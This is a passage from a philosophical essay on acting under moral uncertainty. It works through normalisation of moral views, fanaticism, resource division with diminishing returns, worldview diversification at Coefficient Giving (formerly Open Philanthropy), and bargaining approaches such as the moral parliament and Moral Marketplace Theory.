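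Fussiness still reduces the gain after normalisation. If success becomes ten times rarer and the same effort still raises its chance by a relative 10%, the raw gain on the fussy view falls by a factor of ten. The standard deviation falls by a factor of about 3.2, so the normalised gain does too. The normalised gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the chance of success instead of the chance itself.

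The case for using variance rests on the principle of equal say, that views with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's choices. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, examined several rules and tentatively concluded that variance captures the principle best. One of their arguments is that a view on which every option is equally good never affects a decision, so we can measure any view's say by its distance from this indifference. For a finite list of options with equal weights, the standard deviation measures that distance.

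Range normalisation does worse by this standard. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman with 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian view that ranges from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 1 per cent in an absolutist view that sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If both views have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent. Variance normalisation gives the absolutist view much smaller units, because a view that puts every act at one extreme or the other has a high variance relative to its range.

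A view's variance can change when one option is split into two that don't differ in any way that matters, like flicking a switch to the left or to the right. In a four-option example from MacAskill and colleagues, two views both have a variance of 54, but such a split changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two halves of a split option together count for as much as the whole. But someone still has to choose the sizes, and in the example with dystopia that choice was enough to change which option won.

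One also has to decide whether to measure the spread over the options in a particular decision or over all the decisions a person might face. The book tentatively prefers the narrow version, mainly because people can use it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad one, partly because any narrow rule can rank A over B, B over C and C over A. When there are only two options, the narrow version also makes the gap between them equal on every view. The donor choosing between Plan B and Plan R would compare 0.7 with 0.3 and pick the brittle plan, even if Plan B were only slightly better than Plan R on View 1 and far worse on the others. Influence would not affect the result, which makes the narrow version a poor tool for deciding how much brittleness should count.

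Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalisation can avoid picking options that are worse on every view, prevent any single view from dictating the choice, and also ignore irrelevant alternatives. If a normalisation meets the first two conditions, adding an option that nobody will choose can change which of the others wins. Armstrong searched for a principled rule with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and thinks that in a certain sense the search failed.

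### Wei Dai's two projects

In 2010, Wei Dai described a case that shows how much can depend on the method used to handle moral uncertainty. Robin Hanson had suggested treating moral uncertainty like any other kind and maximising expected utility. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a negotiation in which each view's bargaining power matches its credence. Bostrom replied to Hanson that many ethical systems don't fit standard decision theory. Dai avoided this problem by considering an egoist who is unsure only about how much she values resources.

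There is a 1 per cent chance that a singleton, a single power in control of everything, will arise. If it does, her prospects are equivalent to a one-in-5-billion chance of owning the universe. If it doesn't, she will own one 5-billionth of the solar system. Project A raises the chance of a singleton from 1 per cent to 1.001 per cent. Project B makes her a million times richer if there is no singleton. She has 99 per cent credence that her utility grows with the logarithm of her resources and 1 per cent that it grows with their square root. Dai chose the figures to favour Project B.

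Dai measured resources in bits of negentropy, roughly the capacity to do useful work or computation. Dai put the universe at 10¹²⁰ bits and the solar system at 10⁷⁷. The table uses base-10 logarithms and assigns zero utility to owning nothing.

| View | Credence | Project A | Project B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 99% | 66.6 | 72.6 | B, by 5.9 |
| Square root | 1% | 2.002 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.000 × 10⁴⁸ | A, by 2 × 10⁴⁵ |

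Weighted by credence, Project B's lead on the logarithmic view is about 5.9, while Project A's lead on the square-root view is 2 × 10⁴³. By this method she would work on Project A, even though she thinks the square-root view is almost certainly false, and she would still do so if her credence in it were one in 10⁴⁴. In a negotiation, the logarithmic view would have 99 votes to 1, and she would work on Project B. Dai found both methods intuitively attractive and left open which was right, or whether a third was better.

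Part of this result comes from an arbitrary choice of unit, which shouldn't affect a decision about how to spend one's life. If we count resources in universes instead of bits, every square root shrinks by a factor of 10⁶⁰, while the gap between two logarithms stays the same. Project A's lead on the square-root view becomes 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so Project B wins easily under plain addition.

A more principled scale doesn't solve the problem, however. Suppose both views agree about the value of doubling her share of the solar system. Project A's lead on the square-root view is then worth about 300 billion logarithmic units. Weighted by her one per cent credence in that view, the lead is 3 billion, while Project B's weighted lead is only 5.9. Project B would come out ahead only if she put the odds against the square-root view at more than 50 billion to one.

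### Fanaticism

A decision rule is fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of an enormous stake override everything else. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a simple case in which both moral views are already on a common scale. On a moderate view, one option is worth 10 and another is worth 5. On a fanatical view, the same options are worth 5 and 1,000,000. With a credence of 0.00001 in the fanatical view, the options' probability-weighted averages are about 10 and 15, so under a rule that favours the higher average, a person should choose the option she is 99.999 per cent sure is wrong.

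Infinite stakes are a worse problem for averaging. Suppose that a man can save ten lives by telling a lie, and that he has 1 per cent credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he averages across the views, he should not lie. But he should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and then both options have an average of minus infinity. If infinite rewards are possible too, the averages become undefined and the method can't rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks" the method. They don't think he can avoid the problem by giving absolutist views zero credence, because serious philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held them.

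Their main reply is that ordinary decisions have the same problem. There is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and whatever keeps that chance from determining all our decisions should also deal with fanatical moral views. They add that absolutist views may only rank acts, without any fact about how much worse one is than another. Alternatively, the man could compare the two views' scales differently. If lying is equally important on both views, but the value of a life is not, then the utilitarian's reason to lie can be stronger than the absolutist's reason not to. In their example it is 99 times as strong, so he should lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least a 99th of his credence in absolutism.

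Baker doubts that we can borrow a solution from ordinary decision theory. One candidate is to cap how much any stake can count. With a cap of 100, the moderate option wins in Baker's simple case. But suppose someone has a credence of 0.49 in a view on which 100,000 is at stake and 0.51 in a view on which 10,000 is at stake. Both stakes exceed the cap, so they count equally and she has to follow the second view, even though ten times as much is at stake on the first. Another candidate is to ignore any view one knows to be false. This may justify ignoring a stranger's promise of godlike rewards in exchange for one's wallet, but Baker argues that nobody knows every high-stakes moral view to be false. If a modest view is plausible, so is a version of it on which everything matters a little more, and as the stakes are raised step by step, there is no obvious point at which one knows the resulting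 view to be false.

Normalisation prevents fanaticism, but Baker thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. Suppose a person is evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a religion modelled on the hero of *The Big Lebowski*, which recommends taking it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalisation would instead give the two views equal influence over her choice.

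MacAskill and colleagues can answer that they propose using variance only for views that can't be compared, and that differences in stakes should count wherever a comparison exists. That is fair, but it doesn't help with the views that matter most here, Moorhouse and MacAskill's bounded and unbounded ones. These are all forms of utilitarianism and have much in common, so they are among the best candidates for comparison. If they can be compared, variance can't be used as a safeguard, and a small credence in the unbounded view could determine the whole decision.

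### Whether comparison is possible at all

Some philosophers think that comparing moral views is always or nearly always impossible. John Broome holds that most theories of value are incomparable, so averaging can rarely help. The general argument is that a moral view is only a ranking of options and gambles, and that infinitely many scales fit any such ranking, so no single scale is the right one.

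Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, offers a limited reply. Suppose Clara is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. She knows that if beauty matters, one unit of it is worth one unit of pleasure. Both of her views value pleasure in the same way, so she can use it as the common unit. If her credence that beauty matters is 0.4, a plan that produces 4 units of pleasure and 12 of beauty is worth 4 + 0.4 × 12, or 8.8, and she should prefer a plan that produces 10 units of pleasure. If her credence is above one-half, she should prefer the plan that includes beauty. Tarsney claims only that Clara has no reason to give up this comparison just because other pairs of views can't be compared this way.

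Cases like this also count against treating equal variance or equal range as the true comparison between moral views. MacAskill and colleagues consider two utilitarian views. The first counts only humans, and the second counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half a human's. A world with 100 people and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first view and 500 on the second. Equalising the ranges would make each person worth a fifth as much on the second view as on the first. It is strange to require someone who comes to care about animals to conclude that people matter less than she had thought.

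They conclude that a moral view includes a scale, which determines how much is at stake, as well as a ranking of options. For example, someone who used to favour her family might decide that relatives matter only as much as she had thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she had thought relatives did. She would make the same choices among ordinary options either way, but more would be at stake on the second view. She can therefore be uncertain about the scale too, which suggests giving some credence to each plausible scale and averaging over them.

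That average can depend on which view's unit one holds fixed. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a brittle unit and a robust unit are worth the same, and a 10 per cent chance that a brittle unit is worth 8,000 robust ones. Measured in robust units, a brittle unit is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8,000 on average, or about 801. Measured in brittle units, a robust unit is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 ÷ 8,000 on average, or about 0.9, so a brittle unit counts for only about 1.11 robust ones. The programme of moral reform needed a ratio above 1.25, so it passes on the first calculation and fails on the second, although the person's beliefs are the same in both.

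## Dividing resources among moral views

Someone who can't decide between a brittle plan and a robust one can often split the money between them. Whether this helps depends on how each plan's value changes with the amount spent on it. For the donor, Plan B averaged 0.715 and Plan R averaged 0.6. If each plan's value is proportional to what she spends on it, an even split averages 0.6575. Every other split also averages less than 0.715, so she does best on average by giving everything to Plan B.

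### Diminishing returns

The answer can change if each extra pound achieves less than the one before. Suppose a person has credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in two moral views on a common scale, and the best use of money on each view achieves nothing on the other. Let s be the share of her budget that goes to the first view's cause. With constant returns, her expected choiceworthiness is

0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s)

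which is highest when s is 1. She should give everything to the first cause, for an average of 0.7. If value instead grows with the square root of spending, her expected choiceworthiness is

0.7 × √s + 0.3 × √(1 − s)

which peaks at about 0.76 when s is 84 per cent. She is still just maximising the average, so the split doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Diminishing returns on one view can be enough to justify splitting the money. If returns are constant on the first view and follow the square root on the second, she should give the second cause 4.6 per cent of the money, which raises the average from 0.7 to 0.73. In general, she should move money until the last pound does the same amount of good on each side, after weighting by credence and scale. If the first pound for the second cause does less weighted good than the last pound for the first, she shouldn't split. If returns are constant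 on every view and the views' best uses of the money conflict, giving everything to one cause always produces the best average.

### Humans and digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a case where returns diminish very sharply on one view and hardly at all on another. They argue that future digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. Such minds could need few resources to run, be easy to copy, and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. A total utilitarian would then want to give them everything, even if humanity perished.

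Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, Policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They estimate that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B for a total utilitarian, and at least 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human perspective. The second estimate is high because they expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth, so even 0.01 per cent of it would be far more than humanity has today. The zeros in the table are simplifying assumptions.

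| Policy | Total utilitarianism | Ordinary human view |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0 | 1 |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

Let p be a person's credence in total utilitarianism, with the rest in the human view. Policy C, which gives humans a ten-thousandth of the resources, beats Policy B when 0.9999p + 0.9 × (1 − p) is greater than p, which holds unless p exceeds about 99.99 per cent. It beats Policy A whenever p is above about 9 per cent.

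This assumes that both views have the same scale. Suppose instead that one unit on total utilitarianism counts for a million units on the human view. Then the 0.0001 that Policy C gives up counts for 100, and the most it can gain on the human view is 0.9, so Policy C beats Policy B only if p is below about 0.9 per cent.

A larger scale may justify giving humans a smaller share rather than none. Suppose a share x for humans is worth x ÷ (x + k) on the human view, with k set so that a share of 0.01 per cent is worth 0.9, as Shulman and Bostrom estimate. For someone with equal credence in the two views, the best shares are as follows.

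| Human-view units that one utilitarian unit counts for | Best share for humans | Value achieved on the human view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.997 |
| 900 | 0.01% | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 0.0026% | 0.70 |
| 90,000 or more | nothing | 0 |

The compromise therefore still works at a ratio of 8,000, but not at 10²². The human view is less brittle and takes few resources to satisfy, so it is worth satisfying early, but nearly all the remaining resources go to the linear view. Christiano's remark about mixtures wouldn't lead one to expect this division.

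Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be hard to maintain. Digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to rewrite the rules on tax and property. One possible solution is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the bargain, but it may be wrong to engineer people's preferences so that they consent. Suppose there is an even chance that Policy C would eventually collapse into Policy B. Someone choosing between B and C loses nothing by trying C, so her threshold stays at 99.99 per cent. For someone choosing between A and C, the credence at which C becomes better rises from 9 per cent to about 35 per cent.

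### Worldview diversification

Philanthropists have faced a smaller version of this problem for years. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he co-founded, practised worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Worldviews are broader than moral views because they also include claims about facts and methods.

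Karnofsky also gave the case against diversification. He compared the same two causes as the foundation with $10 million. On his figures, campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as a malaria charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's. They do about 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and none if hens don't matter. It would be a coincidence if the true figure made the two causes about equally good. One worldview is probably a much better guide than the others, and if it could be 10,000 times better, even a 1 per cent chance that it is right seems to justify betting on it. Philanthropists also have less reason than investors to diversify, because they don't go bankrupt if they achieve nothing.

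His first argument in favour relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that, for causes such as farm animal welfare at the level of spending he had in mind, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Giving one unit of money to each achieves 5 + 9, or 14, while giving all ten units to the best one achieves only 5 × 2, or 10. If returns follow a smooth curve that fits his guess, the ideal split gives the best worldview a little over half of the money, for a total of 15.7.

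This argument quickly weakens as the gap between the worldviews widens. On the same curve, if one worldview is 10,000 times as good as each of the others, each of the others should get about one part in 500,000 of the budget. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews with broadly similar expected value, and thought that his met this condition once he allowed for doubts about his whole way of modelling expected value. He found those doubts difficult to formalise, and they have to narrow the gap a great deal, because his own example of the hens suggests ratios of 100 or 10,000 to one.

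Karnofsky also appealed to fairness, since people who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree to fund one another's causes. His other reasons were practical. A funder with experience in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if its opinions change. It can also learn more from its record. A funder that backs ten independent causes, each with a 10 per cent chance of a major success, has a 65 per cent chance of at least one, whereas a funder with a single such cause will probably see none and won't know whether its judgement was bad. He thought these reasons applied to large funders, not to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

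### Coefficient Giving's policy and spending

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, describes four worldviews in *Worldview Diversification*, a current statement of the policy. One prioritises measurable gains in well-being, often for very poor people, and another prioritises preventing global catastrophes. A third emphasises scientific and technological progress, and the fourth emphasises concern for animals.

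Coefficient Giving now considers moral philosophy the most compelling reason to diversify. It argues that worldviews are often incommensurable, with no obvious shared scale, and doubts that even the value of saving a human life could serve as a common unit. It therefore generally divides money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one overall, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. Diminishing returns are another reason to diversify, and would apply even if there were a shared scale.

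This position avoids swamping, but without a common scale, a funder can't show that a worldview's share is too large or too small by comparing what the last dollar achieves under each worldview.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. Its largest announcements concern GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes. Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for those recommendations in 2026, and raised this to $1 billion in July. In November, it announced a further $3.5 billion for 2027–2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

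These figures don't show how the organisation divides its budget among the four worldviews. In an online discussion that Dalva started about the July increase, one participant said that Coefficient Giving now publishes only selected grants rather than an overview of them all. Someone asked about the split, but nobody answered.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives a practical example of diminishing returns. Because the organisation expected much more money from its main funder and from others, it decided to spend faster and halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of global health and well-being grants. A health grant may now cost up to $100 per year of healthy life saved, up from about $50.

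The organisation also wants its own standard to match GiveWell's, since it could otherwise do more good with the same money by moving it to whichever had the higher standard. This rule, equalising the last pound, works here because health grants have a common unit. In his letter, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, extends the rule, saying that an extra dollar should do roughly the same amount of good in any of the organisation's funds. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that its worldviews have no shared scale. But Berger says only that the organisation "sometimes" equalises across causes, and that it still faces some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews.

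Berger and Otis Reid disagree about what diversification adds once the standards match. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants add a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification alongside the organisation's riskier grants for policy and research. Reid thinks the comparison of standards already captures this benefit. Reid seems right if the standards measure everything that matters, but Berger's view makes sense if the method behind them might be wrong.

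### What fixed budgets miss

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere 2023) shows that a funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year can miss changes that would be better by every worldview's standards. Suppose two causes produce incomparable goods, called greens and reds. The table gives illustrative figures for how much output each cause would gain with an extra $1 million and lose with $1 million less.

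| | Move $1 million | Greens | Reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | From red to green | +10 | −2 |
| Year 2 | From green to red | −4 | +6 |
| Both years | | +6 | +4 |

After both moves, each cause has received the same total as before, but the funder has more greens and more reds. Anyone who values either good should approve. The fixed budgets also imply inconsistent trade-offs. The funder acts as if one red were worth more than five greens when it refuses the first move, and as if one green were worth more than one and a half reds when it refuses the second.

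This objection applies even if worldviews are incommensurable. The gain comes from spending money on each cause in the year when it achieves more, so it doesn't depend on an exchange rate between greens and reds. Nor does either side have to value the other's cause, so such deals can be useful even if each worldview always rates its own cause highest, which one reader had doubted. A fund that can save and borrow can make the same gain by itself.

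Open Philanthropy had already departed from fixed annual budgets by 2017. Sempere quotes its plan to let money in each pool be saved for later, and its principle that it should sometimes give up a modest amount of good by one worldview's standards for an unusually large amount by another's. The sixfold increase in the 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations also shows that its present budgets aren't fixed. So the example refutes a simple version of the policy, as Sempere says, although he calls the usual repairs hacks and suspects a deeper problem.

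He prefers to estimate how much progress in one cause is worth in terms of another, then allocate money so that the last dollar does equal good in every cause and year. He concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, but thinks better ones would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. One reader objected that this treats the hard part as solved, because a funder would still have to choose among several possible scales. More research might establish how many hens a campaign helps and what their lives are like, but it is less clear that spending $10 million could settle how much a hen's life matters.

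### Hedging between moral views

A portfolio can also be worth having when returns are constant, if each option might do harm on some moral view. Michael St Jules gives an example with three kinds of charity and three groups they affect. Saving human lives, for instance, might harm farmed animals if the people who survive and prosper eat more meat. The table gives the range of expected effects per unit of money, compared with doing nothing.

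| Spending | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| 1 unit on farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| 1 unit on wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Portfolio of 1, 4 and 5 units | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each charity could be harmful for at least one group. The portfolio is good for all three, even if every effect is at the bottom of its range. For farmed animals, the worst case is −300 from global health, +400 from four units of farmed animal work and −50 from five units of wild animal work, for a total of 50. So a person could be sure that the portfolio has positive expected value on any view on which one or more of these groups matter, although she can't be sure of this for any single charity.

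The same idea works on a smaller scale. A campaign that raises the price of fish might lead people to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken might lead them to eat more fish. Together, the campaigns might lead people to eat less of both.

The argument for the portfolio depends on not knowing how much weight to give each group's column. If all three groups count equally, ten units spent on wild animals guarantee at least 800, while the portfolio guarantees only 110. If effects on people count for 20 times as much, wild animal work could do net harm, and global health becomes the safest choice. As one reader pointed out, if the portfolio is sure to beat doing nothing under a fixed set of weights, at least one of its components must be too, but which one depends on the weights. The portfolio is therefore more useful to someone who can't settle on any weights than to someone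 willing to average over them.

St Jules thinks that a rational consequentialist must reject a portfolio if another is better on some plausible worldview and no worse on any. He also favours portfolios that beat doing nothing on every plausible worldview, but calls this mainly a personal preference. He acknowledges that giving doing nothing this special status fits awkwardly with consequentialism, since consequentialists usually see no basic difference between acting and failing to act. If a worldview includes absolute prohibitions, the good done by other parts of a portfolio can't offset a part that breaks one.

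### One donor among many

Small donors rarely give enough to noticeably diminish returns on their own. If a cause's total returns grow with the square root of its funding, a gift of $10,000 to a cause that already receives $100 million reduces what the next dollar achieves by about 0.005 per cent. Returns are practically constant for a small donor, so averaging across moral views leads to giving everything to one cause.

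The best cause for her to fund may be one whose moral view she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she has the same credences of 0.7 and 0.3, both views have square-root returns, and other people already spend $95 million on the first cause and $5 million on the second. Ideally, the second cause would get about 16 per cent of the total. An extra dollar now does almost twice as much weighted good there as in the first cause, so she should give it all of her $10,000. She would need more than about $12 million before she should give anything to the first cause. A person who wants society's portfolio to be diverse can therefore have good reason to give all of her own money to one cause.

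Whether a donor is small enough for this advice depends on its share of the money its particular causes receive, and Coefficient Giving's share is large in some neglected fields. One commentator instead compared its giving with the world's annual output, and suggested that even Coefficient Giving might be small enough because the $1 billion or so it gave in 2025 was only about 0.001 per cent of that output. Reid acknowledges that the more money goes through GiveWell's grants, the less the next dollar achieves.

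How other funders respond also matters. If a large funder keeps a cause at a fixed share of total spending, it may react to a donor's $10,000 by moving an equal amount of its own money elsewhere, so her choice of cause makes almost no difference. Similarly, Coefficient Giving argues that its $1 billion shouldn't push donors towards either GiveWell or the rest of its global health work, because it aims to keep returns equal between them. A donor who shares its values gains little by moving money within that area. If she gives much more credence to a moral view that large funders neglect, she can probably do more good by supporting causes that matter on that view.

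St Jules's preference for portfolios that are good on every view also raises the question of whose portfolio must meet that standard. If it is the combined portfolio of effective altruists, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, many more of them might have to work on animal welfare to offset possible harm from global health and extinction-risk projects. St Jules doubts that there is any fundamental reason to make decisions as a community, because the group's boundaries are fairly arbitrary. Someone who simply maximises expected choiceworthiness doesn't need to draw those boundaries, because she takes other people's spending as given and compares the outcomes of each gift she could make.

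## Bargaining and proportional shares

A person can treat the moral views in her mixture like several people who all have a claim on her money. Her credence in a view sets the size of its claim, and the claim doesn't grow if the view has a larger scale. This prevents swamping, and she no longer has to compare the scales.

The best-known version is Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes it as an imagined parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence. Wei Dai's egoist would have 99 delegates for one view and one for the other. Under simple majority rule, the 99 would have no reason to negotiate. Toby Newberry and Ord therefore suggested proportional chances voting, in which an option with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning, so that even a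 lone delegate has something to bargain with.

### Jane's fortune

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start with the example of Jane, who wants to give her fortune to charity. On one view she finds plausible, all of it should buy deworming pills for distant children, and on the other, it should all go to local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each view, a principle they call Proportionality.

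Averaging rarely supports a proportional split, because it gives everything to one cause when returns are constant. Suppose Jane has credence 0.6 in a view on which a dollar does five times as much good spent on deworming as on soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a view on which the ratio is reversed. If the two views share a scale, averaging gives the soup kitchens nothing, while Proportionality gives them 40 per cent.

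In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd (2022) discusses a similar donor, who is torn between global health and the long-term future. On this approach, each view owns part of a person's resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop it into Moral Marketplace Theory. Jane imagines a representative for each view, who owns a share of her fortune equal to her credence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. Jane's two representatives have nothing to trade, so 60 per cent goes to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

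Giving each moral view its own share of resources also limits how much a demanding view can require. Plant (2022), in a paper for the Happier Lives Institute, considers someone with 10 per cent credence in Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor. Averaging across moral views pushes her to give nearly everything, but with proportional shares she gives around 10 per cent, or a little more.

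### Trading away what matters less

Representatives with opposed aims can waste the whole budget. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme because it creates happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them and so favours contraception. If each representative spends half the money on her own cause, the effects cancel out. Both would rather pay for malaria nets than achieve nothing. With f, c and m as the shares spent on fertility, contraception and malaria, the two views' values are

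total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Separate spending is worth 0 on both views, while spending everything on nets is worth 3 on both. The representatives therefore agree to fund nets, although each thinks a dollar for her own cause does more than three times as much good as a dollar for nets.

Plant thinks such a deal can fail when one side is much richer. A representative with £1,000 may prefer to fund her own cause and let an opponent with £1 cancel a little of it. That is true if the only possible deal is to pool all their money. But each of them could move just £1 to a cause they both like. The richer one would give up only what her opponent was going to cancel anyway, so both would gain.

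When several deals would benefit everyone, the representatives need a way to choose among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in a draft of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a solution that comes from the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option a that maximises

Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of a on view i, pᵢ is the credence in that view, and Π means the terms for all the views are multiplied together. The disagreement point, dᵢ, is the value on view i of what happens if the talks fail. An option is eligible only if uᵢ(a) is at least dᵢ for every view.

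Because the formula multiplies gains, the scale of each view's values doesn't affect the ranking. If every value on one view becomes a thousand times larger, the product for every option rises by the same factor. The formula also favours sharing the gains. Between two equally weighted views, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents because credence has already determined each representative's share. Their disagreement point is the outcome in which each representative spends her own share separately.

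To see how this affects a robust plan, suppose the donor is now divided between only two views, with credences of 0.7 and 0.3. The best plan on each view is worth 1 on that view and 0 on the other. A robust plan is worth 0.6 on both, and returns are constant.

| Rule | View 1's favourite | Robust plan | View 2's favourite | Value on View 1 | Value on View 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
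| Shares without trade | 70% | 0 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Moral Marketplace Theory | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Nash with exponents, starting from shares | 42.5% | 57.5% | 0 | 0.77 | 0.345 |
| Nash with exponents, starting from zero | 25% | 75% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Averaging gives the robust plan nothing, because 0.6 is less than 0.7. Every form of bargaining gives it more than half the money. View 2's representative gives up her favourite plan entirely, and View 1's gives up part of hers, because a pound spent on the robust plan has value on both views. If a unit on View 2 counted for a million units on View 1, averaging would switch all the money to View 2's favourite plan, and no other row would change.

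This argument supports robust plans without relying on diminishing returns, but it doesn't count against brittle views. Even if View 2 is extremely fussy, its representative would still own 30 per cent of the money.

### Trades across several decisions

Representatives can also trade one decision for another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of extinction or to support homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The values on the two views, in that order, are:

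| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The money matters far more than the killing on total utilitarianism, and the reverse is true on common-sense morality. Jenny should therefore let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk. That plan is one unit worse than the best plan on each view, whereas tossing a coin for each decision would be worth 0 on both.

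But the representatives can't make this deal if Jenny considers the decisions one at a time, because neither then has anything to offer the other. The formula then recommends the coin tosses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and they think any grouping of decisions smaller than her whole life is arbitrary. The obvious remedy is to bargain over a plan for her whole life, but nobody can do that in practice.

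Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily keep four combinations in mind, so she should bargain over all four. That gives the right answer here, but it has the odd consequence that someone who can plan further ahead may have to act differently today from someone with the same credences and a worse memory.

### Jackson cases

Sometimes the right choice is one a person knows isn't the best, because trying for the best would be reckless. Philosophers call these Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson. Susan's decision to split the drug between the woman and the chimpanzee is one. Literal proportional shares can go badly wrong in such cases, as Kaczmarek and colleagues show with the example of a flooded mine.

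In a flooding mine, 10 giraffes are trapped in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. A rescuer can block one shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If the rescuer blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. Partially blocking both washes debris into the water and kills them all. The rescuer is evenly split between Singer's view, on which every animal counts equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe.

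| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

(The paper gives 16 and 8 for blocking neither, which doesn't match its count of survivors, but the argument works with either pair.) If the bricks were split equally between the two views and each half were used separately, every animal would die.

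The solution is to give each representative a lottery ticket instead of bricks. Her chance of deciding what happens equals the credence in her view, and she can make contracts before the draw. Without a contract, the lottery has an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it, as they would at any credence in Singer's view between 20 and 80 per cent. Outside that range, the representative more likely to win would prefer the lottery to leaving both shafts open.

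Lotteries are harder to accept when no compromise exists. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent credence that this would violate his rights. The representatives can't agree, so they hold a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of telling her to push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a version without the lottery, in which she takes the option that was most likely to win it. She then leaves the man alone, but the minority view has no influence in cases like this, much as under My Favourite Theory.

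### Views that regard this world as lost

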